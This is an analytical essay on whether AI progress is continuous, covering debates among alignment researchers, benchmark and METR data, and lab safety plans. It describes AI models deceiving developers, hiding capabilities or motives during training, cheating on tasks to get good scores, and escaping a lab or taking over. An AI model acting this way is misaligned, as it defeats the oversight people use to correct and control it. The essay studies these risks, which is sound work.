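Byrnes explained why test results might not carry over to deployment even when each AI is only slightly better than the last. Developers have to train and test an AI where none of its available actions would kill everyone, but once they release a sufficiently capable AI, some of its actions could. An AI that is barely more capable than the previous one may therefore have an option that the previous one lacked. Developers could avoid this difference between testing and deployment with a simulation that fools the AI and allows everything the real world allows. Byrnes supported work on such simulations but expected them to be hard to build.

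Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He thought Yudkowsky often confused this with a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Yudkowsky does write that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, so they disagree about how useful that information is. Christiano thought it was very useful, since researchers already had small models of alignment failures to study, and standards for understanding neural networks that they could not yet meet. He also saw no reason to expect a "drastic" leap from training at low intelligence to use at high intelligence, because developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. This is a strong argument against expecting a sudden change in how the AI thinks, but a weaker one against Byrnes's point, which is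 about a change in what the AI has the opportunity to do.

Yudkowsky also argued that many problems, such as an AI deliberately behaving better to deceive its developers, would not show up at safe levels of capability. With no other information, he guessed that deception would appear about midway through the alignment problems of superintelligence, so around half of them would appear after it. Christiano replied that people can study deception in advance. He argued that if they fail to solve it, they die regardless of the later problems, and if they solve it, they can go on to study those problems.

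That seems right about problems that deception only conceals. It doesn't cover problems that first arise when an AI can already win, such as how it acts when it has a real chance to replace its developers. Yudkowsky allowed that researchers could try to produce later problems ahead of time in the laboratory. But they would have to foresee all of them, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked on the real problems, which he thought sounded "possibly kinda hard".

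### The sharp left turn

Soares made a separate argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expected AI systems at some point to become very capable in areas far beyond their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He predicted that their alignment would not carry over with their capabilities, and called this the "sharp left turn". Capabilities could also outgrow alignment gradually, although the name suggests a sudden event and Soares probably imagined one.

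Yudkowsky's list explains why an AI's capabilities might improve without its goals moving closer to those its developers intended. If an AI has a false belief, it makes wrong predictions, and training corrects it. The methods it learns for finding out what is true also help with new subjects. But training doesn't correct a goal that matches the developers' goal in every training case and differs only elsewhere. For example, one customer service AI might learn to solve people's problems, while another learns to make people report that their problems are solved. As long as customers can tell whether their problems are solved, the second AI has to solve them to get good reports, so both AIs get the same score. More training could make both much more capable without bringing their goals closer together.

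The human case is again Yudkowsky's main evidence. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and for a long time their desires served that end fairly well. By his account, even farming, which began about 40,000 years into the 50,000-year rise of modern humans, did not immediately break this connection. Contraception came in a late burst of technology. A developer watching this process for trouble would have seen a long and reassuring record until almost the end.

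Christiano agreed that an AI learns a good model of its environment more reliably than it learns a general habit of being nice. But he thought natural selection was a weak comparison and animal breeding a better one, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thought humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of these humans then took over the breeding and ran it carefully, he thought it might not break down until far beyond that range. His comparison assumes that the breeders can distinguish a friendly human from one who is pretending, and making that distinction may be the hardest part.

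In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes also set out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. He traced part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side imagines. That difference matters because people who check an AI's work at every step can correct its aims when it enters a new area, but an AI working alone for months gets no such correction. Byrnes ended up mostly pessimistic, though he suggested some approaches that might work.

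A gradual left turn should be much easier to deal with than a sudden one, because the AI's aims should go wrong in some harmless areas first. So for alignment to stay hard, something else must stop people from finding and fixing problems as they appear. Perhaps they can no longer judge the AI's work, as at Byrnes's level Z, or the AI hides what has gone wrong.

### Training away the visible failures

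Iteration can itself contribute to AIs hiding their misalignment, as in Christiano's 2019 story of influence-seeking AIs. If Yudkowsky is right about training against a detector, a developer who makes many small corrections may teach an AI to hide a little more each time.

Suppose developers train a hundred AIs. Ninety are aligned, eight are misaligned in ways that tests reveal, and two are misaligned but pass every test. If the developers throw away the eight, two of the remaining 92 are misaligned, or about 2%. Suppose they instead retrain the eight until they pass, which fixes four but teaches the other four to hide the problem. Six of the hundred are then misaligned. That is fewer than the original ten, but the tests no longer detect any of them, so the developers are likely to feel much safer than they are.

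The example also suggests that developers should discard a bad system and find out why it went bad, instead of retraining it until the symptom disappears, and that they should keep some tests that they never train against. Both are expensive, and both become less reliable if the AI can work out when it is being tested. Yudkowsky thought an AI that understood its situation could deceive people into thinking it didn't.

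Yudkowsky often imagined AIs that conceal their abilities while they wait for a chance to act. Christiano expected less of this, because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects strongly against any that hold back. He therefore expected slightly less impressive AIs to appear before one that could develop molecular nanotechnology. This selection is less effective against hidden motives, since an AI can do excellent work and still want the wrong thing. Christiano agreed that above some level of capability, AIs with many different motives would perform well in training, because doing so would preserve their influence.

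He also agreed that developers could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures would not force them to solve it in time. A commenter under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a 2025 post by Max Harms of MIRI, gave some early evidence. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sometimes cheated egregiously to get a good score on a task. The companies knew about this before release, couldn't fix it quickly enough, and released the models anyway. The commenter added that the problem had become less severe and would probably continue to do so until AI reached superhuman ability. These failures show that a company can release a system with a known problem, but they are not evidence that training had taught the models to hide anything, because the cheating was in plain sight.

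### A year or two of warning

Byrnes expected researchers to eventually build a learning algorithm that would go from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in perhaps a year or two. He thought that people would waste that time, that the safety problems they found would not have easy solutions, and that competition would prevent a pause. He said the situation would be different if the transition took thirty years. Kulveit saw a decent chance of stopping at around human level, because AI might become alarmingly good at manipulating people before it became fully general.

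In 2022, Christiano still expected a short transition, probably lasting years but possibly months, and he said this made alignment harder. But he thought, as Shah later did, that AI able to greatly speed up AI research could do the same for alignment research.

### The dispute over the 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence and would almost certainly fail, so governments should halt the race to build one. Some reviewers who also feared an AI takeover replied that the argument depended on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which the book didn't defend.

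Clara Collier made this charge most directly in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*. She found two sentences about fast takeoff in the book's introduction and no argument for it. In her view, the claim that people would get only one shot depended on current AIs being too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn much by studying them. She argued that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would give people more than one shot. Yudkowsky had denied, in response to an earlier version of the review, that his arguments depended on fast takeoff, but she did not believe him.

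Harms, responding for MIRI, said the book's fictional takeover deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until after humans have lost control. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers detect late. Space agencies would have only one real attempt to deflect it, though earlier missions would have taught them a lot. If a weaker AI tried to take over and failed, people might learn something useful, but they would still have no experience with an AI that could succeed. He said current research was relevant but insufficient.

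Harms was right that useful practice is possible before an attempt that has to succeed the first time. But his asteroid comparison doesn't show that the attempt will fail. An agency that had deflected a series of slightly smaller asteroids would have good reason to be confident about the next one. So the question is still whether success with weaker AI is good evidence about stronger AI.

In the comments, Collier agreed that she had tied the book too closely to an intelligence explosion. She still thought the book required "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. She pointed to the story's AI, Sable, which its developers leave to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable realises that it can change itself to gain new skills, forms a workable plan to escape, and comes to think in a way its overseers can't follow. Another reader objected that earlier versions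 of Sable had had similar thoughts, and that its developers' technical advances were no stranger than those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Bensinger added, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that the overnight run was based on how o3 had recently behaved on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning puzzles.

Those answers make Sable look less like a jump, but they strengthen Collier's other objection. She asked why the lessons from existing models should be useless for containing Sable if it is only a more intense version of them. The book describes safeguards as shallow tricks that deep capabilities will eventually defeat, and she complained that calling one shallow and the other deep assumed the conclusion without arguing for it. She also doubted that there was a single level of intelligence at which an AI could take over the world. Whether it could would depend on how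 people and other AIs responded, and on slow work such as biological experiments, which a clever AI may not be able to speed up much.

The philosopher William MacAskill thought Yudkowsky and Soares had skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He expected that people in that period would have a lot of AI labour to help with alignment and would get a much better idea of what the first superintelligent systems would be like. Like Kulveit, he divided the problem into stages. The first was whether humans could align or control an AI just below AGI, the next was whether they could do the same for AGI with that AI's help, and so on for more capable systems.

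Bensinger replied that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one, but you would probably still die. He doubted that progress would stay steady all the way to superintelligence, since trends usually hold for a few years before new ones replace them.

In MacAskill's picture, AI advances through many small steps, and whether that is safer than a single leap depends on how risky each step is. Suppose a single leap to superintelligence has a 50% chance of a fatal alignment failure, and developers take ten smaller steps instead. If each step has a tenth of the original risk, or 5%, the chance that at least one goes fatally wrong is still about 40%. If each has a hundredth, or 0.5%, the total falls to about 5%. Gradual progress therefore helps a great deal only if the risk of each step shrinks much faster than its size. That might happen, because each AI can help to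 check the next, and methods need to generalise only a little at a time. But at some step an AI may first get a real chance to take over, and smaller steps don't obviously make that moment less dangerous.

Bensinger first took MacAskill to be urging the world to race ahead. MacAskill denied this and said he wanted ways to slow an intelligence explosion. His best guess was that once AI had fully automated AI research, one year would bring three to five years of progress at the current rate, and he put the chance of a much larger explosion at perhaps 10–20%. He put the existential risk from AI at 1–10%. Bensinger had argued that anyone less than 90% confident in all the assumptions behind a safe gradual path must accept a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book did not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He asked how anyone could be so sure that current work, if merely insufficient,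 would remain insufficient even with help from near-human AI and extra time gained through other safety measures.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with techniques like today's. But Yudkowsky and Soares often moved from this to the unqualified claim in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he found the possible arguments for that step dubious.

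Replying to Collier under Harms's post, a commenter who appears to be Harms conceded that the book does not show that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. He thought it might be easy to predict what a godlike AI with the wrong goals would do, but much harder to predict how good alignment research will be when somebody first builds one. For that reason, he wanted the world to invest far more in alignment research while trying to slow the development of more capable AI.

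## Has AI progress since 2018 been continuous?

In 2018, Christiano and Grace had to argue mostly from the history of other technologies. AI now has a longer record, although most of the usable measurements begin in 2023. These measurements show one modest jump in general ability, in September 2024, and faster progress since then. No company has kept a long public lead.

### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

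*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) presented the best-known evidence for jumps. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one test, models had to add, subtract and multiply two- or three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at about 68 billion parameters.

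Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring usually produced the jump. The arithmetic test gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each part of a ten-part answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. When p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. When the researchers scored models by the number of wrong digits instead, the improvement was steady. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also made ordinary image networks seem to gain abilities abruptly by choosing a harsh enough score.

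This explains the shape of most of the curves, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because many real tasks are also all-or-nothing. A program with one bad line may not run. If an AI's plan to escape from a laboratory has ten steps and the AI can manage each with 70% reliability, the plan works about 3% of the time, rising to about 60% if each step is 95% reliable. Developers would see this increase coming if they measured each step, but not if they recorded only successful escapes.

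Some thresholds also seem to remain when the scoring changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain point, and then they improved. This pattern held even under scores that gave partial credit. All of this work concerns how abilities change with model size, which isn't quite the same as how they change over time. If a developer makes each model many times larger than the last, abilities can jump from one model to the next even if they improve smoothly with size.

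### Single tests and a combined index

Scores on individual benchmarks still jump. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score rose from 0.5% around the benchmark's release in March 2026 to 62.7% in early September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Anthropic released the two models less than seven months apart.

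Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As Globaia explains, the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, and gives each model a single score. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. It recalculates the whole index as it adds results, which can shift old scores by a few points.

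On this scale, Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 and Fable 5 scored 162.5. The top score has lately been rising by about 14 points a year, so the difference equals about eleven months of progress at that rate. Fable 5 came less than seven months after Opus 4.5, so the gain was faster than the trend, though Opus 4.5 was about three points behind the best model at the time. The gain was also much smaller than the one on FrontierMath.

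The two results are compatible because test scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. Epoch combines mathematics tests using a standard formula, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. If we treat FrontierMath's hardest tier as one typical question, the rise from 10% to 88% over 12.5 points makes a about one third. On the same curve, going from 0.1% to 1% would take about seven points, or six months at the frontier's pace, but hardly anyone would notice because news coverage focuses on the steep middle of the curve.

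The combined index is therefore better evidence about general ability, but averaging many tests can hide an abrupt change in one of them. If an AI suddenly became good at deceiving its testers, the index might barely change. Christiano had predicted smooth progress only for abilities that developers were working hard to improve, and almost all the tests in the index measure such abilities.

The one formal bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky also concerned a single test, the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this at least a 16% chance of happening by the end of that year and Christiano had given it 8%, so the result favoured Yudkowsky by a factor of about two.

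### How large was the jump in September 2024?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In September 2026 data from Epoch AI's index, o1-preview scores 135.8 and o1-mini 136.6. The previous best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released 84 days earlier, scores 130.0.

AI Impacts' method measures how many years early an advance arrived. At an earlier rate of six points a year, o1-preview's 5.8-point gain would have taken 0.96 years. It took 0.23 years, so o1-preview was about 0.7 years ahead of trend. This result depends on which earlier rate is used, and at least three choices are reasonable.

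| Earlier rate | Basis for the rate | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | Epoch's estimate for the period before April 2024 | 0.5 years ahead | 0.6 years ahead |
| 6 points a year | Epoch's line through the record-setting non-reasoning models | 0.7 years ahead | 0.9 years ahead |
| 3 points a year | The gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.7 years ahead | 2.0 years ahead |

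The last row probably exaggerates the jump. GPT-4 was about three points above Epoch's fitted line when it came out, so a trend that starts there looks flatter than it was. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-preview runs from 132.2 to 139.3, which at six points a year puts the model anywhere from less than two months to about sixteen months ahead of trend.

None of these figures comes close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required for a substantial discontinuity, and almost no jump could. Ten years at six points a year is 60 points, while the entire rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5 in June 2026 was 36. If OpenAI had released GPT-5 a month after GPT-4o in 2024, with nothing in between, the jump would have equaled about three and a half years of progress. AI Impacts would not have called that substantial, though the developers would have lost more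 than a year of practice on intermediate systems.

The ten-year standard is still useful for comparing AI with other technologies, and by that standard o1 was a far smaller jump than the atomic bomb. But it is a poor guide to whether people can keep up, because it measures each jump relative to how fast the field was already moving. For alignment, it would be more informative to compare each jump with the time developers need to test a model and fix the problems they find. A jump worth nine months of progress could matter a lot if a thorough investigation takes six months.

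### The trend became steeper

Progress also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each curve predicted the performance of later models. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures, where two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

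In its September 2026 update, Epoch estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and other models by 6. On the day o1-preview came out, the trend lines for the two groups were almost five points apart, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. This fits a pattern Grace noticed in other technologies, where a jump often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress.

Epoch had earlier dated the change to April 2024. Its summary of that analysis gives a rate of about 8 points a year before then and about 15 after. Reasoning models could still be the cause, even though OpenAI didn't release its first one until five months later. A trend line that can bend but not jump has to bend early to fit a later jump in the data, so the two dates may describe the same event. Epoch also cautions that several things changed within a few months. Companies trained models to reason,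 used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and gave models more computing power to use while answering.

The acceleration may not be general. It appears on measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on huge numbers of problems because a computer can check the answers. Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

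The data also don't determine what kind of curve AI progress is following, because several accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well as straight lines did. People who agree about the past few years can therefore disagree about the next few, as Yudkowsky warned in 2021. Epoch has at least made a testable prediction. If the linear trend holds, the best model at the start of 2027 should score about 170, with a 90% range from 166 to 176.

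METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how it works. METR collected tasks ranging from software steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and timed people on them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

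METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling roughly every three months. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, at 16 hours or more, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. This made it hard to tell from the measure whether progress was speeding up again.

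The apparent trend also depends on the success rate chosen. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post, uses the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In the post's interpretation, progress stagnated after GPT-4, was rapid while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to roughly its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. On that reading, part of the acceleration was companies catching up after a slow period.

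### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument depended on AI improving AI. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes how some observers see researchers' growing use of AI as the beginning of an intelligence explosion, while others see people using better tools, as they always have.

For much of 2026 the evidence came mainly from the companies themselves. Anthropic asked 18 of its researchers about Mythos Preview, and one thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated how much AI was helping researchers and concluded that it was probably not enough to explain how good Mythos was. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and thought its staff survey was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.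 METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to confidential data, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on the company's version of Epoch's index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

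METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI assistance alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. But according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR called the figure uncertain and did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version. METR argued that a burst of hiring, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for this argument.

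The evidence for a lasting acceleration depended heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, one could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress afterwards. METR also had scores for three internal models that Anthropic trained between July and October 2026, and these stayed on the steeper trend. Distinguishing a single jump from a lasting acceleration requires later data points, which the public didn't have.

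Anthropic's rate of progress also differs from the industry's. Epoch's line for the best model from any company stayed straight from September 2024 to June 2026, with no visible second acceleration. Anthropic's best public model was about three points behind OpenAI's in October 2025 and slightly ahead by June 2026, so some of Anthropic's speed may have come from catching up. But the straight line doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, because research might have slowed without it if new ideas are getting harder to find.

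Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR had good reason to distrust these answers, but they could be roughly right and still fit a 1.9-fold improvement if AI made about half the work twelve times faster and did not speed up the other half. That other half might be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run. The speed of future progress would then depend on how soon AI takes it over. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic withheld that part of the analysis as well. Anthropic had written in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that AI able to design its own successor was "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

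### How smooth progress could become very fast

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy assumes that AI improves continuously with research effort. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the software. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible.

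In a simple calculation, human effort alone increases effective compute about threefold a year, and the gap takes eight years to cross. When Davidson modelled human investment more carefully, it took twelve years. When he let AI take over research tasks as it became able to do them, it took five. The median fell to about three years when he included his uncertainty, including the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work. The last part of the takeoff is the fastest because AI is doing most of the research by then.

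One of Davidson's examples, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces, shows why. Suppose 20,000 good researchers take two years to double the quality of AI software, which is 40,000 years of work. Discoveries get harder, so suppose the next doubling after AGI takes a hundred times as much work, or four million years. Training an AGI takes so much computing power that a tenth of the hardware used could afterwards run 100 million copies. They would finish in about two weeks by simple division, though Davidson put it at about a month.

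The copies would also have to wait for things they can't do or speed up, such as large experiments. Economists use a parameter, ρ, to describe how much one scarce input holds back the rest, and Davidson sets it at −0.5. With that value, the standard formula implies that if AI can do tasks that make up a share a of the research, even unlimited AI labour on those tasks speeds research up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − a)². This limit is 4 when the share is 50%, 25 at 80% and 100 at 90%, so the possible speed of research can rise sharply while the share rises smoothly.

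In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research, if the amount of hardware stayed the same. Their central quantity is r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement in software brings the next one sooner, whereas below 1 progress continues but slows down. They argued from past gains in algorithms that r could well be above 1 at first, but acknowledged great uncertainty. This quantity plays the same role as the exponent in the 2008 argument about self-improvement, but researchers can at least try to estimate it.

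Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes a month. Ten doublings then take a little over six months if r is 1.2, ten months if r is 1, and about four and a half years if r is 0.7. In each case, software becomes about a thousand times better and passes through every level on the way. A developer who hoped to study the intermediate systems would have a reasonable amount of time in the slowest case and very little in the fastest.

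### How long does a lead last?

Leads among publicly released models have been short since GPT-4. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for roughly a year, but the next longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position changed 17 times from February 2024 to the summer of 2026, and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. Rivals also caught up quickly after the one clear jump, o1-preview. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that anyone could download and that scored four points higher than o1-preview.

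These counts treat two models from the same company as separate leaders, which makes the companies look more evenly matched than they were. Ten of the thirteen reasoning models that set a record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. OpenAI held the top position three times for about six or seven months each, with its newer models replacing its older ones. But its margin was often small. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 156.2 and 155.0, a difference of about a month's progress.

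The leading models were still close later in the year. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes five models from three companies within five points of one another in July, on a different index by the firm Artificial Analysis. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on that index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A model can lead narrowly overall but widely in a particular skill. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* printed a comparison in which Fable 5.2 scored 65% on a simulated robotics test and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 30%.

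Models that anyone can download have also followed closely. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. At its recent pace, the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain eight points, so the lag looks longer when measured in points than in dates. By either measure, the lag is much closer to what Hanson expected in 2008 than to what Yudkowsky expected.

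However, public rankings leave out unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic had three internal models better than anything it had released. Other companies may have such models too, so Anthropic wasn't necessarily far ahead, but outsiders can't measure the leads that matter most for a local takeoff. If a company's best models speed up its own research, it has a reason to use them before selling them, and a four-month lead becomes more valuable as research gets faster.

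### World output

World output has not doubled within four years, let alone within one, so Christiano's forecast of a slow takeoff is unresolved. The International Monetary Fund estimates that output grew a little over 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, about as fast as when he made the forecast. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

AI companies have grown much faster than the economy. Todd calculated that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. He doubted that this could last, because there was not enough computing power to serve so many customers. AI revenue can grow this fast for some time before it noticeably affects world output, because it starts as a tiny share of the total.

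Christiano's economic forecast is harder to meet the sooner very powerful AI arrives. Suppose AI doubles world output during 2029. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would also have to double over the previous four years, 2025 to 2028. If it grew by 3% in each of the first two years, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two. AI might improve smoothly and still fail this test, as Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky had both suggested, if it became very capable before businesses had time to use it.

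## How have laboratories' plans built on continuity fared?

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI have assumed gradual progress in their safety plans. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), for example, proposed releasing increasingly powerful systems and learning from running each one, so that people would seldom have only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI also wanted to give the public and governments time to adapt while the stakes were fairly low.

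OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described early AGI with a slow takeoff as the safest combination, partly because a slow takeoff leaves more time to solve safety problems by experiment. But OpenAI also thought that AI able to speed up its own development might change the world surprisingly fast, and that the final stages of the transition would probably be quick even if the first ones were slow. AI projects might then have to agree to slow down at critical moments. OpenAI also promised to change its plans significantly if releasing models came to do more harm than good.

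OpenAI stated the premise of continuity more directly in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It had once imagined AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It reasoned that if AGI comes in a jump, developers can only practise for it by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, and releasing the current system helps them learn.

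Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in its statement on safety and alignment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025), he thought the statement made OpenAI more likely to release a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He had some reason for concern, because the version that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* called OpenAI's earlier caution "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems.

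Continuity makes evidence from earlier models more relevant, but a developer still has to decide what to do when that evidence is inconclusive, so continuity doesn't justify the burden of proof that Brundage objected to. OpenAI itself wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive", and that it might test riskier models in secure settings or offer them only to trusted users.

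### What Google DeepMind assumed

The most careful version came from a team led by Rohin Shah, who in 2019 had called gradual takeoff his biggest reason for optimism. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. It assumes nothing about calendar time, as Shah also did in his later interview.

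On this assumption, DeepMind can plan for the capabilities that might appear over the next several increases in scale, test its methods as it goes, and leave stronger systems for later. It doesn't need methods that would work on an arbitrarily powerful AI. It can also prepare defences before it needs them. One of the paper's examples is strengthening sandboxes, the isolated computers on which developers run AI systems, before any AI can break out and copy itself elsewhere.

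Shah and colleagues thought developers could cope with some surprises. A model should not go in a single step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Surprises should be rare enough to handle with reasonable effort. A sudden gain should affect only a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

One major laboratory's safety plan takes much of its evidence from the 2018 debate. It cites Grace's historical count as evidence that jumps are rare, and both Grace and Christiano as evidence that particular arguments for AI being an exception are weak. The plan therefore depends partly on a count in which Grace found more jumps than she had expected.

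They also had newer evidence about how well developers can forecast a large model's performance from smaller ones. Gadre and colleagues had predicted a larger model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of its computing power. Owen's forecasts of scores on broad tests for models trained with ten times as much computing power were off by up to 20 points. An error of 20 points is small compared with a leap from chatbots to superintelligence, but it could be the difference between a model that usually fails at something dangerous and one that usually succeeds.

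Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct on a single task. In the two they described, training computation increased about tenfold. They acknowledged that people often find a smooth measure only after seeing the jump, and that a new way of using an existing model could suddenly make it more capable after its release.

The approach in DeepMind's paper offers little protection if the assumption of continuity fails. The less predictable capabilities are, the wider the safety margins have to be, and in the extreme case adequate protection becomes impractical. If the way people build AI changed enough, DeepMind would have to rethink its approach from the beginning. Shah and colleagues thought that if AI went straight from chatbots to making all human work obsolete, they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

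### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic relied less on continuity. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it wrote that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes through sudden and unpredictable changes. It didn't know how difficult alignment would be, so it planned for several levels of difficulty. In the optimistic case, existing methods are largely enough. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and persuade the world not to build one.

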